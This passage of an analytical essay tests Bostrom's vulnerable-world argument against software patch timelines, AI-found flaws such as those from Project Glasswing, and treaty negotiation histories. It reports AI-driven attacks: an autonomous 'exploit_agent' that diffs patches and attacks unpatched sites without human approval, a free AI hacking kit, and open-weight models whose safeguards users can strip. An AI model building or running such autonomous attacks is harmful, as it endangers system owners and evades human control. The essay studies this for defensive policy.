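Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* compares the hunt for n-days to a game of spot the difference. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the changed lines tend to show where the flaw is. This used to be slow work for specialists. Language models make it much faster because they need little more than the two versions and the maker's notes on what changed, whereas finding a zero-day can mean searching an entire program.

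Software makers therefore face something like Szilard's dilemma. A company can keep a flaw secret while a few engineers fix it, but it has to give the fix to all the program's users, some of whom are attackers, so the secrecy ends just as users begin installing the fix. Withholding the fix would be no better, because every user would remain exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently.

The best-known example is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the American National Security Agency developed and reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May the WannaCry worm used it to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. On 27 June NotPetya used it too, causing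 damage that American officials put at about $10 billion.

Owners had 59 days to install the March fix before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Most of the computers that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available. WannaCry slowed mainly because a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. Despite the publicity, some machines were still unpatched when NotPetya struck six weeks later. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so a single unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

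### What the averages measure

Google's security analysts track time-to-exploit, the time from the release of a flaw's fix to the first known attack on that flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means the attack came before the fix. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response unit Mandiant, concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a fix exists.

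The average covers only flaws known to have been attacked, and a few early attacks can lower it a lot, so it doesn't show that a typical flaw is attacked a week before its fix. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws five days after their fixes and a tenth 115 days before its fix, the average is −7 days, even though the fix came first in nine of the ten cases.

The average also depends on which attacks are discovered. EternalBlue's time-to-exploit is about two months if WannaCry counts as the first attack, but roughly minus five years if the NSA's own earlier use counts.

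Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit 127 flaws in 2025, with an average of eight zero-days a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, with an average of 11 zero-days a month. If the totals and the zero-day counts cover the same flaws, the share that were zero-days fell from about three quarters to a little over 60 per cent. Attackers exploited more zero-days a month, but their use of n-days grew faster. Google's average time to exploit could therefore rise towards zero in 2026, which would look like an improvement even though attackers were exploiting more flaws of both kinds.

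A fix is still useful after the first attack. Two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the fix came out in July 2025, and at least three more did so later. An owner who installed the fix promptly would have been safe from the later groups, at least if the earlier ones had not already broken in.

Google saw attackers exploit 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. The true share must be higher, because some attacks go unseen and some of the flaws had been public for only a few weeks when Google counted. Even so, a newly published flaw is very unlikely to cause harm. But defenders don't know in advance which flaws will, and they have a growing number to sort through. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

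Meanwhile, owners have become slower at installing fixes. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the study as finding that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. It also quotes the
study's finding that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in the American government's catalogue of those known to be under attack, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 per cent of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

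These figures probably overstate how quickly the average owner patches. According to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), the patching data came from over a billion records supplied by Abbasi's employer, Qualys, which helps customers find and fix flaws. Organisations that pay for such help presumably patch faster than those that don't. Qualys also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that patching is too slow.

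Google's figure is an average over flaws, Verizon's is the median time organisations take to finish fixing them, and the two companies study different flaws, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show that owners are exposed for 50 days. But both figures suggest that attackers move faster than owners, and 43 days would be too long even if attackers usually waited a month.

### Four days in August

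In August 2026 the maker of PaperCut, a program offices use to manage printers, disclosed two flaws. Researchers using AI took no more than a day to produce working attacks. An attacker started developing one on the fourth day and broke into a first victim less than four hours later, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*. The security firm GreyNoise eventually identified at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries.

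The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of the organisations identified, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt. But an organisation patching at the median speed in Verizon's study would have been about five weeks too late.

Defenders had even less time in October, with the flaws known as PHP2Shell. The flaws affected PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and had gone unnoticed for more than ten years until a researcher using AI found them in a week. The Costa Rica News reports that a cloud company detected an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the official fix. A video of an attack and an early copy of the repaired code also appeared before the fix, so attackers could start comparing the repaired code with the old version while most website owners had nothing to install. In the following days, people posted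 hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work, most of them probably written with AI, and security teams had to spend time ruling them out.

A month later, Google reported finding an automated system, exploit_agent, on a server left open to the internet. It was set up to compare popular website software before and after each fix, work out what had changed, and prepare an attack. It would then launch the attack against sites still running the old version, without waiting for a person to approve each step. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google called this the first time it had seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in with no human involved. Google did not show that every attack the system prepared succeeded, or that every stage of every intrusion was automatic.

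Only eight months earlier, Mandiant had written that it did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Google still says the intrusions it describes rely on old weaknesses such as stolen passwords and missing updates. AI lets attackers try these weaknesses faster and against more targets. But AI tools also generate a lot of traffic, which makes attackers easier to detect, and the tools sometimes send them after targets that don't exist.

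Attackers also need less skill than before. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit that, it said, lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours. The kit's developer had published it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October, but nobody can recall the copies and modified versions that still circulate. The kit does much of the work of an attack for its user, whereas someone who reads a written method in biology still has most of the work to do.

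### The machinery that already exists

Defenders already have a standard procedure for handling new flaws, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and agrees to wait before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a convention of waiting 90 days from discovery or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days from the fix. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and the weeks after a fix give owners time to install it. The researchers who repaired DNA screening software in 2025 borrowed this practice.

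When several companies or projects use the same faulty component, they often agree on an embargo. They all keep the flaw secret while they prepare their fixes, then release them on the same day. This is Szilard's 1939 scheme on a small scale, except that the secrecy is meant to last only until the fixes are ready.

Embargoes depend on outsiders learning nothing useful in the meantime, and AI has made this harder. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the Cambridge computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who found that his own AI agents could locate a flaw when he knew only "roughly what it was about". He could have been exploiting it well before the fix was public. The programmer Simon Willison commented that discovery at this speed seems incompatible with the way open-source projects now handle embargoes. (Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read and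 reuse, and much of it depends on volunteers.)

Madhavapeddy's observation is one person's experience with one flaw, and as a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, he knew better than most people where to look. If it holds generally, software now fits Bostrom's description of an information hazard in which knowing that something is possible is most of what someone needs to do it. An embargo among 50 people would then be less secure than one was five years ago, even if each person were just as discreet, because a smaller slip would be enough to reveal the flaw.

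Governments can order some system owners to act. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, issues emergency directives that require civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect a vulnerable system, sometimes within days. These directives do not bind private companies, which own most of the machines. India's agency, CERT-In, asked organisations in May 2026 to fix flaws already under attack on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible", but did not require it.

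Automatic updates reduce installation delays the most because the owner does not have to decide anything. They suit phones and laptops better than hospital equipment or factory controls, where an update can interrupt something important. They also require a great deal of trust in the supplier. The attackers behind NotPetya first spread it by taking over the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program.

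All this helps with new flaws of a familiar kind, but defences against a new kind of attack may take much longer. In *Reaction to New Security Threat Class*, Elovici and Rokach (2014) searched scientific papers, trade articles and patents for the first mentions of five kinds of attack, including phishing and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Scientists usually started publishing within about a year of the first report. The first patent took two years for some kinds of attack and five or more for others. Elovici and Rokach infer a period of two to three years without an effective product. This inference is rather weak, since companies can sell a defence without patenting it and a patent does not mean that a product works.

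### Why faster agreement would not help much

In the sum R + A + I from earlier, A, the time spent on agreement, is close to zero for most software flaws because a program's maker and its owners both want the flaw fixed. I, the time spent on implementation, can run to weeks or months, because the fix works only where it has been installed, and thousands or millions of owners each decide when to install it.

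Suppose 100,000 organisations run a program, and each unpatched one is equally likely to install the fix on any given day, at a rate that leaves half of them unpatched after 43 days. Real owners differ a good deal, and many patch in the first week. Under this assumption, the share still exposed after *t* days is 2^(−t/43). On the fourth day, when the PaperCut attacker started work, about 94,000 organisations would still be exposed. The number would not fall below 10,000 until day 143. If automatic updates cut the time for half of the organisations to patch to two days, 25,000 would still be exposed on the fourth day, but only about 800 after two weeks.

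An emergency summit could do little to improve these numbers. A government might get more owners to install updates by making it compulsory, but someone would still have to test each update, schedule downtime and deal with anything that broke. Small utilities and hospitals have few people who can do this.

Some machines can't receive a fix, so their owners have to replace them or find some other way to protect them. In October 2026 attackers broke into refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets. The manufacturer, Danfoss, said that most of the affected controllers were older models that no longer received updates. Investigators have not confirmed how the attackers got in, and there is no public evidence that they used AI.

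Defenders can usually act without waiting for the manufacturer. France's incident-response agency, for example, advised owners to take the controllers' management pages off the public internet. Eurasia Review suggests that large organisations should decide beforehand who may order such restrictions and which services have to keep running. The decision then takes minutes, whereas it can take days in an organisation that hasn't prepared. Bostrom thinks planning in advance would help a world for the same reason.

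### Project Glasswing

In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public, and on 7 April launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software use the model so that they could repair their own products before attackers had anything similar.

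This project is a useful test of improvised coordination. A private company recognised the danger early, and within weeks a group of firms that often compete with one another were working on it together, without a treaty or law to bring them together. The project relied on existing security teams and the disclosure conventions just described, but no institution had been set up for this purpose.

After about a month, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000, of which 400 were serious. In June Anthropic extended the project beyond the original partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

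It is much harder to find out how many of the flaws have been fixed. Anthropic has published no total for its partners because they were still keeping most of their findings confidential. One encouraging example is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Mozilla controls the browser's code, employs people to work on it and can send updates to users automatically.

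The record is more complete for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May, the software's maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, or 14 per cent. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed and that it had probably missed some fixes in its count. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

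Later counts, which include flaws of every severity, show that the backlog has grown. The May figures come from Anthropic and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates from time to time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
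| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports already waiting, even if no more arrived. This estimate overstates the work, because more than 3,000 of the reports went out without an independent check and some will turn out to be harmless, mistaken or duplicates. But it also leaves out the time owners take to install repairs, since a flaw counts as fixed once the maintainer releases a repair.

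VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes a harsher view. Its author, Patrick Garrity, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside the dashboard, and calls the result a staggering failure. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gave this lower number wider publicity. Garrity himself says that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, which probably explains part of the gap between 217 and 629. He has independently traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws, but Anthropic has at least as much interest in its project's success.

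Garrity's stronger criticism is about the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service as not being security flaws. They had confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the rest. Anthropic says outside reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they examined. The two figures cover different sets of reports, and a reviewer may accept a bug as real when the maintainer sees no danger in it. A volunteer still has to read each report to determine whether it describes a security flaw.

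He also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which he takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. He may be right, although this share, 0.45 per cent, is about twice what Google found for all flaws disclosed in 2026. Two cases are far too few to support any conclusion. If Glasswing worked as intended, there would also be few attacks on the flaws it found, because owners would have fixed them first.

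Anthropic gives another example of how much it helps when the people who find a flaw also fix it. Companies using Claude Security, a separate product running a generally available model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They were fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to pass from Anthropic through a reviewer to an unpaid maintainer.

### How long was the head start?

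Anthropic expected that other companies would soon build models as capable as Mythos Preview. The most worrying case is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot monitor its use or recall released copies, and users can remove most of its safeguards.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading open-weight models from Chinese developers with earlier closed ones to measure how long open models take to catch up. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven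 months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, defenders would have had from 7 April until between early August and early November to prepare. By 2 November, close to the later date, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them.

The head start may be longer than AISI's measurement suggests. AISI warns that the measurement doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. A later test supports this caution. According to The Decoder, British and American government evaluators found that a newer open model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with such attacks.

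In another way, the estimate is too generous, because an attacker doesn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview to exploit a flaw whose fix is already public. The FBI found that the people using ARTEX mostly ran it with cheap Chinese models. Price is hardly an obstacle either. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with the closed models it compared and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weaker of the two open ones. The lag therefore protects mainly against the discovery of new flaws, and much less against attacks on machines whose owners haven't installed an existing fix.

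Four months would be enough to deal with one flaw. Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious one, and if owners then took the 43 days in Verizon's study, the whole job would take about two months. But when thousands of reports reach the same few maintainers at once, the reports have to wait. A longer head start would help only if maintainers fixed more flaws per day or received fewer new reports. Faster agreement between the partners would have made almost no difference, but paying more maintainers before April might have helped quite a lot.

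### Why a software flaw is not a black ball

The most obvious difference between a software flaw and a black ball is that the flaw can be repaired. Once a machine has the fix, the flaw is no longer dangerous there, however many people know about it. Easy nukes could not have been fixed this way, because nobody could change what happens when a current passes through metal. The tool that finds a flaw can also help to write its fix, and Anthropic hopes that models like Mythos Preview will eventually let developers catch most flaws before releasing their software. If they do, the present danger may be temporary.

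Victims can also recover. After WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the worst attacks on record, companies restored their data, replaced their computers and went back to work. An attack on power or water supplies could do more damage, and software that everyone shares could spread the damage widely, but no attack so far has come close to what Bostrom means by devastation.

The attackers are also different. Many want money, which usually requires a victim who can pay, and spies generally prefer to go unnoticed. Few have any reason to want civilization to end. The spread of exploits therefore provides a lot of evidence about how quickly a capability can reach people who will misuse it, but very little about how many of those people belong to the apocalyptic residual.

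These differences limit the comparison, but not all of them weaken Bostrom's argument. Software supports his premise that the interval can be very short, or even negative, at least when the dangerous thing is pure information and the materials are everywhere. It also shows that a fix can take weeks to reach everyone who needs it even when nobody objects, a cause of delay that his account of treaties leaves out. Defenders developed disclosure deadlines, catalogues of known flaws and automatic updates through decades of attacks, each of which society survived. They could not learn this way from a technology that could devastate civilization the first time somebody misused it.

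## How long do treaties and international institutions take to form?

Unlike software makers and their customers, governments facing a shared danger usually need years to agree, and then they still have to make the agreement work. The six treaties compared below took between one and twelve and a half years to draft once formal talks began, and three have still not taken effect.

### The stages of a treaty

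After somebody recognises a danger, governments have to give a negotiating body a formal mandate to draft a treaty on a defined subject. Getting to that mandate can take longer than everything that follows. Armies used poison gas on a large scale from 1915, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use in war but let states keep their stocks. The working group that led to a treaty abolishing those stocks first met in 1980. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and the talks that produced a complete ban began 40 years later.

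Even a mandate doesn't guarantee a negotiation. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that drafts many of the world's arms treaties, works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 1995 it agreed on a mandate for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, but its members still haven't negotiated it.

Once negotiators have settled a text, governments can sign it. Signing expresses support and obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the state is fully bound only after it ratifies. That may require a vote in parliament, agreement between ministries or new domestic laws. The treaty enters into force for the states that have joined once enough of them have ratified it. *Article 36* of the UN Watercourses Convention sets a typical rule, under which the convention took effect 90 days after the 35th ratification. States adopted the convention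 in 1997 but did not reach 35 ratifications until 2014.

A treaty in force may still have no inspectors, laboratories or budget. In the sum R + A + I, the time spent on agreement (A) includes the stages from mandate to entry into force, and I includes the time spent putting inspectors, laboratories and a budget in place. States can work on both at once, as they did in two of the cases below.

### Six treaties compared

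The times in the table run from the start of formal talks. For the landmine treaty, that is Canada's invitation to negotiate, and for the Biological Weapons Convention, it is Britain's first draft. The times exclude the years between recognition of a danger and a mandate to negotiate. For treaties not in force, they run to November 2026.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text adopted | Opened for signature | In force | Years of talks | Years from text to force | Verification in late 2026 |
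|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | December 1971 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 2.4 | 3.3 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12.5 | 4.7 | Permanent inspectorate |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | September 1996 | No | 2.6 | 30 so far | Monitoring stations, but no on-site inspections |
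| Ottawa landmine treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Members report on themselves |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025, without its annex | Not yet | No | 3.5 | 1.5 so far | Pathogen-sharing system still under negotiation |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | May 2024 | September 2024 | No | 2.1 | 2.5 so far | Oversight body not yet at work |

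Across these six cases, the median time from the start of talks to a text is two and a half years. The cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that drafting seldom takes decades.

### Weapons bans with and without inspectors

Biological weapons were easier to reach agreement on than chemical weapons, but the two had been treated as a single problem. Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with them separately. President Nixon renounced the American biological arsenal in November 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. After that, the United States had little left to give up in a treaty. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on a combined treaty in March 1971, and negotiators had a text by the end of that year.

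Negotiators could also move quickly because they left inspections out of the convention. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and ratified the convention, then expanded its secret biological weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no other government had the right to send inspectors. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

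States tried from 1995 to 2001 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took five times as long to negotiate, and inspection was one of the hardest subjects. The treaty requires members to declare their stocks and factories and admit inspectors to them, and it allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of another. Because states began setting up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1993, its inspectors could start work within weeks of the treaty taking effect in 1997. Destroying the declared stockpiles took much longer, and the United States did not finish until July 2023.

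Inspection was only one reason for the ten extra years. The major powers had large chemical arsenals, and it took the end of the Cold War to bring them to an agreement. Inspectors might have missed the Soviet biological programme, since equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. But a government with the right to visit Sverdlovsk would have had a better chance of learning what had happened there.

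### Forty-four vetoes

The test ban talks ended on 9 August 1996 without the consensus that the Conference on Disarmament requires, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September.

The nuclear test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), these were the states with nuclear weapons or the means to develop them. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, which is more than enough ratifications to bring almost any other treaty into force. But nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*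 (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

A state that could build nuclear weapons has reason to want such a rule, because the treaty then cannot bind it while leaving a rival free. But the rule also lets any one of the 44 states block the treaty for everyone. If each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within 30 years, and decided independently, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, though. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

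The stalled treaty has still had some effect. There were more than 2,000 nuclear tests before it opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. North Korea carried out six of the later tests, and India and Pakistan carried out the rest in 1998. None of the three has signed the treaty, and no other state is known to have tested since it opened. The treaty doesn't explain the whole decline, because Russia and the United States had already stopped testing by the end of 1992. The restraint may also be weakening. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, after accusing Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny.

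States also paid for most of the verification system without waiting for the last ratifications. Floyd says the monitoring network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

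### Leaving out the major powers

The landmine treaty avoided this kind of deadlock because its supporters did not wait for everyone. In May 1996, talks run by consensus under an older weapons convention produced restrictions on landmines but no ban. That October, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every willing government to return by December 1997 and sign a ban. The negotiators in Oslo could decide by a two-thirds majority. When the United States asked for an exception for Korea, the others refused, and it did not sign. The treaty took effect 29 months after Axworthy's invitation.

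Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out of the treaty, and together with the United States they held most of the world's stockpiled mines. Even so, members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and each government that joins makes some people safer, whatever the others do.

The Marshall Islands ratified the treaty in March 2025, 27 years after signing it. In the same month, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving it because of the threat from Russia. Those four countries and Finland had left by the end of February 2026. Bostrom had warned of such reversals.

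A coalition of the willing would be far less useful against a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. Bostrom writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls. Even a state with no hostile intent might refuse them because it values its citizens' privacy. The coalition could still work without reluctant states if its members controlled something every attacker needed, such as a scarce material made in only a few countries.

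### The two most recent treaties

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020. Its members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, missed a May 2024 deadline and adopted what the WHO calls the world's first Pandemic Agreement a year later. They left one of the hardest subjects, the sharing of pathogens, to a later annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic data, and in a pandemic participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026).

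Nobody can sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement until member states adopt its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). They were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The latest round of negotiations ended on 13 November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. After the annex is adopted, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

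In September negotiators were still discussing what "pathogen with pandemic potential" meant and which laboratories and databases would take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. But in November the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that the real deadline was the next pandemic.

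International rules can take effect sooner when they bind every country that does not object in time. Amendments to the WHO's older health regulations work this way. Members adopted one set in June 2024, and it took effect for most countries in September 2025, although the United States rejected it.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, drafted its AI convention in roughly two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). Ten parties signed on the first day, and 21 had signed by June 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. According to LexBlog, the convention takes effect three months or slightly more after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council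 members. The European Union counts only towards the five, because it is not a Council member. Even if four more countries ratified before the end of November 2026, the convention could not bind anyone until 1 March 2027.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business site, reports the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the wait. Governments gain a good reputation by signing, but the body that would interpret the convention and monitor its application starts work only once the convention is in force. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but mainly symbolic for now. Ordinary parliamentary delay could also account for much of the wait. Because the convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, its progress is poor evidence of how fast governments would respond to a technology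 that threatened mass deaths.

### What studies of treaty delays measure

Larger samples exist for other kinds of treaty, especially trade agreements. *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, a VoxEU article by the economists Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose, covers 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. The negotiations lasted 28 months on average but varied widely. They took longer when more countries were involved or when the countries came from different regions, and were shorter between richer and more open economies.

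KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* compares how long treaties took to enter into force after they were agreed. The median was 3.56 years for 29 treaties on intellectual property and 1.86 years for 21 treaties mostly on other subjects. The second group was faster even though its treaties typically needed 20 ratifications, compared with five for those on intellectual property. Requiring more ratifications therefore doesn't necessarily mean a long wait, provided that the treaty doesn't name the countries that must ratify.

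These averages are biased towards successful treaties because they leave out those that have not taken effect. The test ban has gone 30 years so far without taking effect, and adding it to KEI's group of 21 would raise the mean from 3.4 years to at least 4.6. The median would probably move much less, but a government planning for a disaster should consider the rare, very long delays as well as the typical one.

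The number of countries involved only partly explains how long a treaty takes. *Delayed Ratification* (2011) examines investment treaties between just two states, some of which are ratified promptly while others take years or are never ratified. *Wait 'til next year?*, a dissertation on law of the sea treaties, looks to national legislatures to explain why some states wait decades to ratify texts they helped write.

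*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, the closest study to Bostrom's concern, covers 1976 to 2020 and finds that states are slower to join treaties that impose strong obligations. If that pattern holds for new technologies, states would tend to be slower to join a treaty strict enough to contain a black ball.

### Would governments be faster in an emergency?

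These averages probably overstate how long governments would need in an emergency, because all the figures come from governments that mostly felt able to wait. Nobody thought another year of tariff talks would be catastrophic, and states had lived with chemical weapons and nuclear tests for decades. The longest delays for the chemical weapons and nuclear test treaties came before negotiators had a mandate, and a frightening discovery could plausibly shorten that stage more than any other. Governments can also move quickly on treaties when they want to. The Chernobyl conventions took months, and the Montreal Protocol was in force less than 16 months after its adoption.

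The Pandemic Agreement is a partial counterexample. WHO member states began negotiating it while COVID-19 was still killing large numbers of people, and they took three and a half years to agree on an incomplete text. But vaccines were already in use when the talks began, and the treaty was meant for the next pandemic, so delegates may not have felt they were negotiating in an emergency.

A simple inequality helps to show when Bostrom would be right that a greater danger can also make cheating more tempting. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost a state L, that the state's compliance lowers the probability of catastrophe by q, and that it could gain G by cheating. Complying is in its interest if

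qL > G

Doubling L makes compliance more attractive only if G less than doubles. When the danger is a weapon that could defeat a rival, G may grow as fast as L, in which case higher stakes bring no agreement. With easy nukes, G is little more than the cost and intrusion of the controls, so an emergency should speed up agreement more than it would for such a weapon.

The value of q also depends on what other states do. If one holdout alone could let the catastrophe happen, compliance by everyone else achieves less, and some of them may stop complying too. A single refusal can then cause a longer delay than the holdout's share of the problem would suggest.

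Even a fast treaty can miss the 5.3-year window in the earlier worked example, which used invented numbers. Counting from the start of talks, the landmine treaty was in force within that time, but the Biological Weapons Convention took slightly too long, at 5.7 years. Neither had inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which did, took 17 years, about as long as the example's window when the number of capable people doubled every two years instead of every six months.

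A treaty without inspectors can still influence governments. Researchers who reviewed the evidence on treaties' effects, writing for Democracy Without Borders, doubt the value of treaties outside trade and finance that lack enforcement mechanisms. They also found that successful treaties work through social pressure and shared norms, and that entry into force made no measurable difference in itself. The test ban fits this finding, since states that signed it have mostly behaved as though it were in force. But social pressure works only when people can see what a government does, and the Soviet Union hid its biological programme. Social pressure would matter even less to the apocalyptic residual, and a signed treaty gives no protection against them until inspectors, suppliers or police are doing the work it calls for.

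## When has coordination formed within weeks or months, and what made it possible?

Some agreements have formed much faster than the treaties just compared. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals and signed a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Two conventions came five months after the Chernobyl accident, and a binding United Nations resolution came 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In September 2026, AI companies and governments also reached agreements quickly. These cases are the strongest evidence against Bostrom's timing argument. If governments really improvised these agreements, a short reaction window is less worrying than he suggests.

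### The hotline and the test ban

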